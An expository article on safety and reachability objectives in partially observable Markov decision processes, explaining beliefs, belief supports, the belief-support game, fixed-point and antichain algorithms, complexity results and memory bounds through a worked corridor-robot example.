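# Safety objectives over beliefs and belief supports in partially observed decision processes

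## Hidden states, beliefs and belief supports

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the true state of its surroundings. At each step the agent picks an action, the state changes at random in a way that depends on the action, and the agent receives an observation that gives only partial information about the new state. Engineers use the model for robots with noisy sensors, aircraft collision avoidance, medical treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain, and dialogue systems that must guess what a speaker wants. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) adapts an older illustration of the ordinary Markov decision process, in which a frog jumps between lily pads. In the POMDP version, there is fog on the pond and the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on.

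An agent that sees the state can check the rule "never enter a bad state" before every move. If the state is hidden, the agent needs a version of the rule that refers to something it can work out from its own past actions and observations. This can be its belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, or its belief support, which is just the set of those states. A POMDP with finitely many states has infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, so when designing an algorithm, it is important to know which safety questions can be answered from the supports alone.

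### The model and a small example

A POMDP consists of finite sets Q of states, A of actions and O of observations, together with a transition function T. T(o, q′ | q, a) is the probability that taking action a in state q produces observation o and moves the process to state q′ (notation from Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*). An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which the observation always identifies the state.

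Some authors attach observations to states instead of to transitions. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, give every state one fixed observation, so the agent sees which group of look-alike states it is in. The choice is a matter of convenience, because one can translate either kind of model into the other with at most a polynomial change in size, as Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revelations*.

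A run of the process is an infinite sequence of states, actions and observations. The agent sees only the actions and observations, and its history is the finite sequence of those so far. A policy (many papers say "strategy") assigns to each history an action or a probability distribution over actions. It must therefore assign the same action or distribution to two runs with the same history, even if one of them is a step away from an unsafe state. A policy may use the whole history, which grows without limit. A finite-state controller is a policy that uses only a fixed, finite amount of memory.

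A robot is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, with a pit at each end. Its two actions, L and R, move it one cell left or right with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1, so L in cell 1 and R in cell 3 each drop it into a pit with probability 0.9. A single absorbing state, "pit", stands for both pits. The robot can never leave this state, and it can tell when it has fallen. In the version with a sensor, the robot sees "edge" in cell 1 and "interior" in cells 2 and 3, even though cell 3 also borders a pit. In the version without a sensor, all three cells look alike.

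### Beliefs and Bayes' update

Suppose the agent's current belief is b, so that b(q) is the probability of being in state q. It takes action a and observes o. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(q′) = Σ_q b(q) · T(o, q′ | q, a) / T(o | b, a)

The sum in the numerator runs over all states q in which the agent might have been. The denominator T(o | b, a) is the probability of observing o after taking a from belief b. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so the update is defined only when this probability is positive.

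In the corridor with a sensor, suppose the robot knows it starts in cell 3. It plays L, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and sees "interior". Cells 2 and 3 both look like "interior", so the observation doesn't change the probabilities, which are 0.1 for cell 3 and 0.9 for cell 2. The robot plays L a second time and sees "interior" again. It is still in cell 3 if both moves failed, which has probability 0.01, and in cell 2 if exactly one move failed, which has probability 0.18. Two successes would have taken it to cell 1 and shown "edge", so the observation rules that out. The new probability of cell 3 is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.18), or about 0.053.

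The same count works for any number of steps. After n moves L, each followed by "interior", the robot is in cell 3 only if all n moves failed, with probability 0.1ⁿ. It is in cell 2 if exactly one of the n succeeded, with probability n · 0.9 · 0.1ⁿ⁻¹, which equals 9n · 0.1ⁿ. Hence

P(cell 3 after n moves) = 0.1ⁿ / (0.1ⁿ + 9n · 0.1ⁿ) = 1/(1 + 9n)

which runs 0.1, 0.053, 0.036, 0.027 and so on. The decline is slow, considering how reliable the motors are. Each further "interior" is evidence that the moves have been failing, and that evidence works against the natural presumption that a robot which keeps driving left has gone left. The sequence approaches zero and never gets there, and no two of its terms are equal. Long stretches of "interior" are rare (three in a row have probability 0.028, four about 0.004), but every one of them can happen, and a guarantee that covers all possible histories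 has to cover them too.

### Where the belief state comes from

An agent maintains a belief, a probability distribution over states, instead of simply acting on the most probable state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, argue that a good agent must take its own degree of uncertainty into account, since a robot that is lost should perhaps stop and look for a landmark. The belief is also a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, its past actions and observations provide no further information about the current state.

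That result comes from control theory and operations research in the 1960s. Recent papers usually trace POMDPs to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP model, Striebel with a proof that the belief suffices in a wide class of control problems, and Åström and Aoki with formulating finite-horizon versions at about the same time. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, then made the idea computable by proving that, with finitely many steps left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. A finite list of linear functions therefore describes it over the whole infinite set of beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues later brought this work into artificial intelligence.

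Because the belief is sufficient, we can replace the POMDP with the belief MDP, which has beliefs as its states and no hidden state. Taking action a in belief b leads, for each possible observation o, to the updated belief b′ with probability T(o | b, a). The agent always knows its current state in the belief MDP because it can compute its own belief, and policies of the POMDP correspond to policies of the belief MDP. In the corridor, action L leads to the observation "edge" with probability 0.81 from the belief after one "interior", 0.853 after two, and 0.868 after three. These beliefs are different states of the belief MDP with different transition probabilities, and the sequence never returns to an earlier belief.

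### Belief supports and the set update

The support of a belief is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. It has an update rule of its own, which needs no arithmetic:

supp′ = {q′ : some q in supp can move to q′ and emit o under action a}

A state q′ belongs to the new support exactly when T(o, q′ | q, a) > 0 for some q in the old one. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that this updated support equals the support of the updated belief. The numerator in Bayes' rule is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is positive exactly when at least one term is, and a term is positive exactly when b(q) and T(o, q′ | q, a) are both positive. An agent can therefore track the support indefinitely without computing a belief.

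From the support {3}, the move L followed by "interior" gives {2,3}. Repeating that move and observation always gives {2,3} again, so every belief in the sequence 1/(1 + 9n) has the same support, {2,3}. Kaelbling and colleagues give a similar example with four cells in a row, the third of them a recognisable goal, and moves that go the wrong way with probability 0.1. Their agent starts with equal belief in each of the three other cells. After it has moved east twice without seeing the goal, its belief in cells 1, 2 and 4 is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. All three probabilities stay above zero until it finds the goal, however uneven they become.

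The corridor's four states have fifteen non-empty subsets. With a sensor, only five of these consist of states that all give the same observation: {1}, {2}, {3}, {2,3} and {pit}. The whole update rule therefore fits in a small table.

| Support | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | edge: {1}; fall: {pit} | edge: {1}; interior: {2} |
| {2} | edge: {1}; interior: {2} | interior: {2,3} |
| {3} | interior: {2,3} | interior: {3}; fall: {pit} |
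| {2,3} | edge: {1}; interior: {2,3} | interior: {2,3}; fall: {pit} |

One can read the table as a finite MDP, the belief-support MDP, by giving each possible observation some positive probability. The exact probabilities do not matter, and Belly and colleagues use the uniform distribution. One can also read the table as a game, the belief-support game, in which the agent picks the action and an opponent then picks any observation that is possible from the current support. In the game, the opponent can answer L from {2,3} with "interior" forever, an outcome that has probability zero in the MDP. Which reading is appropriate depends on the kind of guarantee one wants.

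The number of supports is finite but can be large, up to 2ⁿ − 1 for n states. Supports are robust to poorly measured probabilities. If the motors worked with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the sequence of beliefs would change to 1/(1 + 4n), while every entry in the table would stay the same. An engineer can track supports by knowing only which transitions can happen, whereas tracking beliefs requires knowing how often they happen, and Junges and colleagues observe that it is not always realistic to ask for precise probabilities.

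However, a support does not distinguish a remote danger from a likely one. If the robot in the corridor plays R after n readings of "interior", it falls with probability 0.9/(1 + 9n), which is 9% after one reading and about 3% after three. The table shows the same possible fall in both cases.

### Objectives

An objective is a set of runs that count as good. Given a set of bad states, the safety objective contains the runs that never visit one of them. Given a set of target states, the reachability objective contains the runs that visit a target at least once. Safety and reachability are duals, since a run fails to be safe exactly when it reaches a bad state. The notation is easy to misread, because Safety(F) in Belly and colleagues means staying out of F, whereas Safe(T) in Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger's *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) means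 staying inside T.

A reach-avoid objective requires the agent to visit a target state and never visit a bad one. Chatterjee and colleagues use a slightly weaker "until" objective, which requires the agent to stay in permitted states only until it reaches the target. The two objectives are equivalent if target states are absorbing and none of them is bad, as Junges and colleagues assume, because the agent then cannot leave the target and visit a bad state later.

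Other problems assign a reward to each step. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards along a run, the total reward is their sum, and the discounted reward is the sum of γᵗ · r_t for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward a hundred steps away is weighted by about 0.6%. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the discounted reward equals the expected total reward if each step ended the run with probability 1 − γ. With bounded rewards, the discounted reward is always finite, but the total reward may not be unless runs end or the rewards eventually stop.

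### Degrees of certainty

A policy satisfies an objective surely if every run that can occur under the policy is good. It satisfies the objective almost surely if the good runs have probability 1. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3, its target is cell 1, and it plays L until it sees "edge". The probability that it has not reached the target after n moves is 0.1ⁿ · (1 + 9n), which goes to zero as n grows, so it arrives almost surely. It does not arrive surely, because a run in which the motors fail every time is possible, even though its probability is zero.

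For safety objectives, sure and almost-sure winning coincide, as *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) notes. Any run that violates a safety objective does so after finitely many steps. Every possible finite prefix has positive probability, so if a violation is possible, the probability of safety is below 1.

Whether a policy satisfies an objective almost surely from a belief b depends only on the support of b. For any policy and objective, the probability of success from b is the average of the probabilities of success from the individual states q, weighted by b(q). This average equals 1 only if the probability of success is 1 from every state in the support, so a policy that succeeds almost surely from one belief also does so from every other belief with the same support. The same is true of success with positive probability, which requires a positive probability of success from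 at least one state in the support.

This shows only that the support of the starting belief decides whether a winning policy exists. It does not show that the policy can rely only on supports from then on, or that the belief-support MDP gives the right answer. This finite model works well for safety and reachability. For some long-run objectives, Belly and colleagues show that it can indicate that a POMDP has a winning policy when it has none, or that it has none when one exists.

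The value of a starting belief is the supremum, over all policies, of the probability of meeting the objective, or of the expected reward when the problem has rewards. A supremum is a least upper bound, so there may be no policy that attains it. In the Tiger problem, a standard textbook POMDP, an agent faces two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. It can listen as often as it likes, and each time it gets a hint that is more often right than wrong. Opening a door ends the game. By listening long enough, the agent can bring its probability of opening the safe door as close to 1 as it likes, so the value is 1. But no policy succeeds with probability 1, because both positions of the tiger remain possible after any finite number of hints, and an agent that listens forever never opens a door. Value 1 is therefore a weaker property than almost-sure success.

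### Two kinds of question

A qualitative question is whether some policy can meet an objective with probability 1, or with positive probability. A quantitative question is how large the probability or the expected reward can be made. In an ordinary MDP the two kinds of question differ little, and one can answer both in polynomial time for safety and reachability. In a POMDP they differ sharply, and three terms describe how.

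Chatterjee and colleagues classify almost-sure safety and almost-sure reachability as EXPTIME-complete. This means that each problem can be solved in exponential time and that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it, so neither has a polynomial-time algorithm.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer on every input, however long it runs. It is undecidable whether the best probability of reaching a target in a POMDP exceeds a given threshold.

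A value is approximable if some algorithm, given any tolerance ε > 0, returns a number within ε of it. Discounted reward is approximable because discounting makes rewards far in the future negligible. The best probability of staying safe is also approximable, and *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for it. The best probability of reaching a target is not approximable, since, as Fijalkow and colleagues recall, no algorithm can tell POMDPs in which it exceeds 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3. Approximability is weaker than exact computability, because an algorithm can bound the best probability of staying safe as tightly as one likes without ever establishing whether it equals, say, exactly 1/2.

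## Avoiding a bad state with certainty

The strictest safety question is whether an agent has a policy under which it enters a bad state with probability 0. For a POMDP with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide this exactly by solving a finite game on belief supports.

### Replacing chance with an opponent

Sure and almost-sure safety coincide because every violation happens within finitely many steps, and every finite run that can occur has positive probability. For example, suppose the robot in the corridor has no sensor, starts in cell 2 and plays L, R, L. It falls if the first move succeeds, the second fails and the third succeeds, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. A longer run may have a much smaller probability, but a product of finitely many positive factors is never zero. A policy that is safe with probability 1 therefore has no violating run.

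If all that matters is which runs can occur, the sizes of the probabilities are irrelevant. We can then replace chance with an opponent who may pick any transition that has positive probability. In their 2009 paper on POMDPs, Chatterjee and colleagues make this replacement and note that the almost-sure winning states for safety are the same in the POMDP and in the game. We can also turn a game into a POMDP by choosing at random among the opponent's available moves.

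If an opponent replaces chance, how much it sees or remembers makes no difference to whether the agent can avoid a bad state with certainty, even when the opponent sees the true state and the agent does not. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, prove that an opponent who can defeat a given policy can do so by looking only at the current state, the agent's action and the number of steps played so far. If the policy can fail, it fails on some run, and the opponent only has to follow that run step by step. Doyen and Raskin, in *Games with Imperfect Information*, add that the agent would gain nothing if the opponent's view were blocked too, because a policy that wins surely must survive every possible run.

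Randomising does not help the agent either. If a randomised policy is safe, replacing each of its random choices with any one of the actions it might have picked gives another safe policy, because every run that can occur under the new policy could already occur under the old one. Finding a safe policy therefore requires neither the environment's probabilities nor random choices by the agent. Random choices can help when the agent has a target to reach, because the opponent can no longer anticipate its moves.

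### The game on supports

The game against the opponent still has hidden states. The subset construction from automata theory removes them by making the agent's support the position of the game. In the resulting belief-support game, the agent picks actions and the opponent picks observations. Let post_a(s) be the set of states that action a can lead to from some state in s. If the agent plays a from position s and the opponent picks a possible observation o, the new position is post_a(s) ∩ o, the set of states in post_a(s) that show o.

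The agent loses if the position ever contains a bad state. Both players can see the position, so the game has perfect information, but it may have exponentially more positions than the POMDP has states.

A bad state may look exactly like a good one to the agent, in which case a position can contain both. The 2009 version of the construction therefore splits each new set into its safe part and its bad part and lets the opponent choose between them, so that every position is entirely safe or entirely bad. This in effect gives the agent an extra signal in bad states. The signal does not change whether the agent can stay safe with certainty, because an agent that does so never receives it. In the corridor, the robot can tell when it has fallen, so no splitting is necessary.

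The central lemma is that the agent has an almost surely safe policy in the POMDP exactly when it has a winning strategy in the belief-support game. Chatterjee and colleagues take the proof, which has two halves, from the 2007 paper.

Suppose first that the agent can win the game. In the POMDP, it tracks its support and plays whatever the winning strategy prescribes for the sequence of supports so far. The true state always lies in the support, so if it were ever bad, the support would contain a bad state and the winning strategy would have lost the game.

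Now suppose that the agent has a safe policy in the POMDP. It can use this policy in the game, treating the observations that the opponent picks as its history. The update admits a state only if some state in the previous support can lead to it, so we can trace each state in the current position back to the start along a possible run with that history. If the position contained a bad state, the policy would have a run that ends there, and it would not be safe.

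The second half takes more care for other objectives. An agent that must visit a state infinitely often, for instance, can fail without failing at any particular step, so the proof has to construct an infinite run from finite ones. Chatterjee and colleagues do this in the 2007 paper using König's lemma, a standard result about infinite trees, and note that the older proof for safety needed only a finite run.

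For safety, the belief-support MDP gives the same answer as the game. Belly and colleagues show that the same supports can be reached with positive probability in the POMDP and in the belief-support MDP, including any that contain a bad state.

### Finding the winning supports

The algorithm starts with every support that contains no bad state and repeatedly deletes those from which the agent can't be sure of staying among the rest. Let T be the set of supports without a bad state. For any set W of supports, define the controllable predecessor

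Cpre(W) = {s : for some action a, post_a(s) ∩ o is in W for every possible observation o}

These are the supports from which the agent can force the next support to lie in W. The algorithm then computes

W₀ = T, Wᵢ₊₁ = T ∩ Cpre(Wᵢ)

By induction, Wᵢ consists of the supports from which the agent can be certain of avoiding bad states for the next i steps. Each Wᵢ is contained in the one before. Every round except the last removes at least one support, so the sequence stops changing after at most as many rounds as there are supports in T. Doyen and Raskin note that the computation takes time linear in the size of the game.

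The final set W is the largest set that satisfies W = T ∩ Cpre(W), called the greatest fixed point. The empty set also satisfies the equation. An algorithm that started with the empty set and tried to add supports one by one would never add any, because nothing the agent has already achieved is enough to make a support safe forever. Deleting supports works better because every losing support has a finite refutation, which the algorithm finds.

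The set W is the winning region for safety. Each support in W has at least one action that keeps the next support in W whatever the observation. Choosing one such action for each support gives the agent a policy that depends only on the current support.

### The corridor with and without a sensor

Without the sensor, cells 1, 2 and 3 all look alike, and any of their seven non-empty subsets could be the robot's support. The robot has no way of standing still on purpose. Its possible moves are these:

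| Support | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | {1} or a fall | {1,2} |
| {2} | {1,2} | {2,3} |
| {3} | {2,3} | {3} or a fall |
| {1,2} | {1,2} or a fall | {1,2,3} |
| {2,3} | {1,2,3} | {2,3} or a fall |
| {1,3} | {1,2,3} or a fall | {1,2,3} or a fall |
| {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} or a fall | {1,2,3} or a fall |

The algorithm starts with all seven belief supports. In the first round it deletes {1,3} and {1,2,3}, because the robot might be in cell 1, where L is unsafe, or in cell 3, where R is unsafe. This leaves {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2} and {2,3}.

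The second round removes {1,2} and {2,3}. Each has one action that avoids an immediate fall, but that action leads to {1,2,3}, which was already removed. The third round removes the three remaining sets, the singletons, because every safe move from a singleton leads to {1,2} or {2,3}. The winning region is therefore empty, so even a robot that knows its exact starting position can't be sure of staying safe forever.

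The intermediate sets show that a robot that knows its cell can be certain of surviving two moves, but no more. From cell 2 it can play L and then R, after which it is in cell 1 with probability 0.09, cell 2 with probability 0.82 and cell 3 with probability 0.09. It then falls on its third move with probability 0.081, whichever way it goes. If the robot had a third action that left it in place, all seven supports would win immediately, because it could stay there forever.

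With the sensor, the algorithm starts with {1}, {2}, {3} and {2,3}. Moving R from {1} or L from any of the other three cannot cause a fall and leads only to supports on this list. The first round therefore deletes nothing, and all four supports are winning.

The resulting policy plays R on "edge" and L on "interior", so it needs no memory beyond the latest observation. The sensor identifies only one of the two dangerous cells and does not distinguish cell 2 from cell 3. But the robot can still avoid the pit on the right by moving left until it detects the left edge.

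If the motors worked with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, neither result would change, because the support tables would stay the same. An engineer who mismeasured the failure rate would therefore still get the right result. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give this robustness to modelling errors as one reason to study qualitative questions.

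However, this only holds as long as no probability becomes 0 or 1. If the motors never failed, the robot without a sensor could start in cell 2 and alternate L and R forever. The algorithm would delete {1,3} and {1,2,3} in the first round and then stop, leaving the other five supports as winning. A failure rate of one in a million empties the winning region again, because the result depends only on whether the motors can fail. An engineer who leaves a rare failure out of the model may therefore get a guarantee that doesn't hold for the real robot, while one who includes every conceivable failure may find that no support is winning.

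### Subsets of a winning support

If the agent can stay safe from a support s, it can also stay safe from every non-empty subset of s. The same policy works because every run that can occur from the subset can also occur from s.

Each round of the algorithm preserves this closure under non-empty subsets. Suppose that s′ is a subset of s and that the agent plays the same action from both. After any given observation, the states the agent could be in if it started from s′ are a subset of those it could be in if it started from s. So if the action takes s into a collection of supports that contains every non-empty subset of its members, it also takes s′ into that collection. In the corridor without a sensor, {1,2} survives the first round, and so do {1} and {2}.

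The reverse is false, because two supports can each be winning when their union is not. In the same corridor, R is safe for one move from {1} and L is safe for one move from {3}, but no move is safe from {1,3}. The agent needs one action that works in every state it might be in, because it doesn't know which of them it is in.

Since all subsets of a winning support win, an algorithm can store just the largest ones. A collection of sets in which none contains another is called an antichain. Without the sensor, the algorithm's successive results shrink from seven supports to five, three and none. As antichains they are

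{1,2,3} → {1,2}, {2,3} → {1}, {2}, {3} → nothing

With the sensor, the antichain of winning supports is {1} and {2,3}. The saving is small here, but one set of k states can represent all 2ᵏ − 1 of its non-empty subsets, so a set of 30 states can replace more than a billion entries.

De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin introduced an algorithm in *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information* that works directly on antichains, without building the full subset construction. The 2007 paper extended it from safety to a much wider class of objectives. At each backward step, the algorithm finds the states that an action is certain to keep inside one of the stored sets. For example, when the stored sets are {1,2} and {2,3} in the corridor without a sensor, the move R keeps cell 1 inside {1,2} and cell 2 inside {2,3}, while L keeps cell 2 inside {1,2} and cell 3 inside {2,3}. The new antichain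 is therefore {1}, {2}, {3}. In the next round, no move is certain to keep any cell inside a single cell, because every move can either succeed or fail, so no cells are left.

If there are several possible observations, an action has to work for all of them, so the algorithm has to intersect the answers for the different observations. This step can be slow, and Doyen and Raskin show why with a problem about graphs. For each edge of a graph, take two sets, each containing every vertex except one of the edge's endpoints. Intersecting these pairs over all the edges gives the maximal sets of vertices that have no edge between them. Deciding whether such a set of a given size exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for the intersection would also solve that problem quickly. Antichains often make the computation smaller, but they do not remove the exponential worst case.

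The largest winning supports can also shrink the policy. Doyen and Raskin build a finite-state controller that uses these supports as its memory states. Each memory state has one safe action, and after an observation the controller moves to any stored support that contains the agent's true support. In the corridor with a sensor, there are two memory states, {1} with action R and {2,3} with action L. If the robot plays R from {1} and sees "interior", it must be in cell 2, but the controller records {2,3}. This loss of precision is harmless because L is safe from both cells. If the agent has to reach a target, the same shortcut can make it loop without getting there, because an action that is safe from a larger support need not make progress from a smaller one.

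Kuijper and van de Pol later developed CEDAR, an algorithm that computes the weakest safe strategy, meaning the one that rules out the fewest actions. It stores pairs of a support and a set of allowed moves, so the step back to earlier supports takes less computation. In the corridor with a sensor, the weakest strategy would allow both L and R from {2}, whereas the simple rule above always plays L.

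### How hard the problem is

The fixed-point algorithm decides in exponential time whether an agent can avoid a bad state with certainty. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and the algorithm takes time linear in the size of the game. If the agent can see the state, the same question takes only linear time. The number of supports that can arise is often far below the maximum, as in the corridor with a sensor, and an implementation can skip the others. The problem is still EXPTIME-complete, and the proof came in several stages over about 25 years.

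Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, gave decision algorithms for games in which each player has information that the other can't see. Later authors recognised these algorithms as the origin of the subset construction for such games. The hardest games in the paper are complete for doubly exponential time. The second exponential arises because a short set of rules can describe a game with exponentially many positions. If the input lists every state and transition, as it does for a POMDP, single exponential time is enough.

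Chatterjee and colleagues then gave a detailed proof in 2007 that games with a target and a hidden state are EXPTIME-hard, based on an earlier proof by Reif. In the proof, a small game imitates a computer whose memory is a long tape of symbols. The agent has to announce the symbol at each place the computer reads. Storing the whole tape would take exponentially many states, so the game can't check everything the agent says. Instead, the opponent secretly chooses one place on the tape at the beginning, and the game tracks only that place. The agent doesn't know which place it is, so any lie might be caught.

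This left safety open. Berwanger and Doyen (2008) settled it in *On the Power of Imperfect Information* by translating parity games, a more complicated type of game already known to be EXPTIME-complete when the state is hidden, into safety games of polynomial size. In a parity game every state has a number, and the agent wins if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. If the agent can win, it can win without any odd number coming up more than 2ⁿ times before a smaller number appears. Counting the odd numbers and treating an overflow as a bad state therefore turns the parity game into a safety game. An ordinary counter up to 2ⁿ would need exponentially many states, but theirs needs only polynomially many because its position is hidden from the agent.

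Chance and an opponent are interchangeable when safety must be certain, so in 2009 Chatterjee and colleagues could carry the result for games directly over to POMDPs. Almost-sure safety in a POMDP is therefore EXPTIME-complete.

### Loops of prime length

The hidden counter also shows how much an agent may have to remember. Berwanger and Doyen used loops of prime length to build small safety games that a player can win only with exponential memory. The 2009 paper adapts this construction to POMDPs and proves the exponential memory bound for both randomised and deterministic policies.

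Take four loops with 2, 3, 5 and 7 states. The agent begins in a visible starting state, and its first action sends it to the first state of one of the loops, each with probability 1/4. It can't tell which loop it is in or how far round it has got, because all the states in the loops look the same. It has one numbered action for each loop, plus a special action written #. They work as follows:

- In any state except the last one of a loop, all the numbered actions are safe and # is fatal.
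- In the last state of a loop, the action with that loop's own number is fatal, and the other numbered actions are safe. The action # is also safe and returns the agent to the start.
- After a safe numbered action, the agent moves one state further round the loop with probability 1/2 and returns to the start with probability 1/2.

The agent can stay safe by counting j, the number of consecutive observations that show it somewhere in the loops. If it is in the loop of length p, it is in the last state exactly when p divides j. So it picks one of the four primes that does not divide j and plays the action for that loop. At j = 6, for example, it would be in the last state if it were in the loop of length 2 or 3, so it plays the action for 5 or 7. Only the action for 7 is safe at j = 30, and only the action for 2 is safe at j = 105.

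At j = 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, all four primes divide j, so the agent must be in the last state of whichever loop it is in. Each numbered action would be fatal in one of the loops, but # is safe in all of them. Until this step, some other action is always certain to be safe, and # is not.

A controller with fewer than 210 memory states can't do this. If it never plays # during a long stay in the loops, then at j = 210 it plays a numbered action that is fatal in one of the loops. If it does sometimes play #, the shortest sequence of memory states that leads to # doesn't visit the same state twice, so it has fewer than 210 members, and the controller can play # at some j below 210. At least one of the primes does not divide that j, and # is fatal in the corresponding loop. In both cases the agent reaches the bad state with positive probability. Randomising doesn't help, because the argument covers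 every sequence of choices the controller might make.

The POMDP in this example has 19 states, including 17 in its loops, a starting state and a bad state. With the first ten primes, it would have 131 states, and a safe controller would need at least 6,469,693,230 memory states. In general, the number of states grows with the sum of the primes and the memory grows with their product, so the memory is exponential in the size of the POMDP. A policy that tracks supports needs at most exponential memory, and Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that exponential memory is both necessary and sufficient for safety.

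Antichains don't help with this example. After j observations in the loops, the support contains exactly one state from each loop, and there are 210 such combinations. Adding another loop state to any of these supports would put two states in the same loop. Those two could never both be in the last position, so # would never be safe, and eventually every numbered action could be fatal as well. All 210 supports are therefore maximal, and the antichain must contain all of them.

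The bound comes from the demand for certainty, which covers even very unlikely events. The agent has an even chance of returning to the start after each numbered action, so the probability of reaching j = 210 on any one visit to the loops is 1/2²⁰⁹, or about 10⁻⁶³. A controller with only seven memory states can usually avoid the bad state for a long time. It counts modulo 7, playing the action for the loop of 7 when 7 does not divide j and the action for the loop of 5 when it does. Its first mistake comes at j = 35, and only if the agent is in the loop of 5, which happens on about one visit in 69 billion. But because the agent keeps returning to the start, it eventually reaches the bad state with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the same is true of every controller with fewer than 210 memory states.

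## Staying safe with less than certainty

When no policy can rule out reaching a bad state, some policy may still avoid it forever with positive probability. Belief supports are enough to decide whether such a policy exists, though the most obvious way of using them does not work. They do not determine how large that probability can be.

### A chain that the supports get wrong

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with four states, 0 to 3, and a single action. State 3 is bad, and the agent can see when the process reaches it, but cannot tell the other three states apart. The process starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 or state 2. It never leaves state 2. From state 1 it either stays or moves to state 3, where it remains. Each random move has probability 1/2 here, though the example works for any positive probabilities.

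The process stays safe forever exactly when its first move leads to state 2, which happens with probability 1/2. The belief-support MDP, however, reaches the bad support {3} with probability 1. After the first move the support is {1,2}. The next observation either shows that the process has reached state 3, which makes the support {3}, or leaves the support at {1,2}. The belief-support MDP gives {3} the same positive probability at every step, so it almost surely reaches {3} eventually.

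In the real process the danger shrinks. After n further safe observations, the probability of being in state 1 is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. The risk of reaching state 3 on the next step is half of that. The probability of surviving every step is therefore

3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 × 17/18 × ⋯ = 1/2

If the belief-support MDP can stay safe with positive probability, so can the POMDP. Like any finite MDP, the belief-support MDP can then reach supports from which it is certain to stay safe, and the POMDP reaches the same supports with positive probability. The converse does not always hold, so the POMDP may be able to stay safe with positive probability even when the belief-support MDP cannot.

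### Betting on a state

A haven is a state from which the agent could stay safe with certainty if it knew it was there. State 2 in the chain is a haven. Chatterjee and colleagues prove the corrected claim that an agent can stay safe with positive probability exactly when it can reach a haven with positive probability while passing only through safe states. The agent need not ever learn that it has reached one.

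Suppose there is a path to a haven q. The agent plays the actions along the path, then assumes it is in q and follows the policy that is safe from the support {q}. If the assumption is right, the agent stays safe forever. If a later observation contradicts it, the agent can do anything. The agent's probability of success is at least the probability of the path, which is positive.

Suppose that a policy never reaches a haven. Then, from every state it reaches, the agent has a probability of at least p^N of entering a bad state within N steps, where N is fixed and p is the smallest positive probability in the model. The probability of staying safe over k successive stretches of N steps is therefore at most (1 − p^N)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

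The 2009 proof sets N equal to the number of states n, which is too small. If the action # were fatal everywhere in the previous section's POMDP with four loops of prime length, the agent could not stay safe forever, but it could still be certain of surviving its first 210 actions, even though the POMDP has only 19 states. Belly and colleagues use N = 2ⁿ − 1, the number of supports. This bound works because an opponent who can force a violation in the belief-support game can do so without visiting any support twice.

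The repair gives an algorithm that first computes the winning region for certain safety. Every non-empty subset of a winning support also wins, so the havens are the states that belong to at least one winning support. The algorithm then searches an ordinary graph for a path of safe states from the start to a haven. This search is quick, so the whole computation takes exponential time, as for certain safety.

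Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that no fundamentally faster method exists, because deciding positive safety is EXPTIME-complete. They start from POMDPs that simulate a computer. In each one, the agent either can be certain of reaching an accepting state or runs at least a fixed risk of ending in a rejecting one. They then make the process restart whenever it reaches an accepting state. If the agent can be certain of acceptance, it can repeat its policy forever and stay safe. Otherwise, it faces at least that risk in every round and eventually ends in a rejecting state. The best probability of safety in these POMDPs is therefore either 1 or 0, and deciding which is as hard as deciding whether the agent can be certain of acceptance.

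In the corridor without a sensor, the winning region is empty, so there are no havens, and every policy ends in the pit with probability 1. A robot that knows it is in cell 1 does best over three moves by playing R, R, L. It falls only if both moves to the right fail and the move to the left succeeds, which has probability 0.009. By symmetry, the smallest possible risk from cell 3 is also 0.009, and from cell 2 it is 0.081. Any three moves therefore carry a risk of at least 0.009, whatever the robot believes, so the robot survives 3k moves with probability at most 0.991ᵏ. The actual chance of survival is much lower than this bound. For example, a robot that starts in cell 2 and alternates L and R has about a 1.2% chance of surviving 100 moves.

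### Where safe runs lead

The exact probability of staying safe depends on the belief, not just on its support. In the chain, the beliefs after successive safe observations all have the support {1,2}, but the probabilities of staying safe from them are 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on, so a table with one entry per support can't give all these values.

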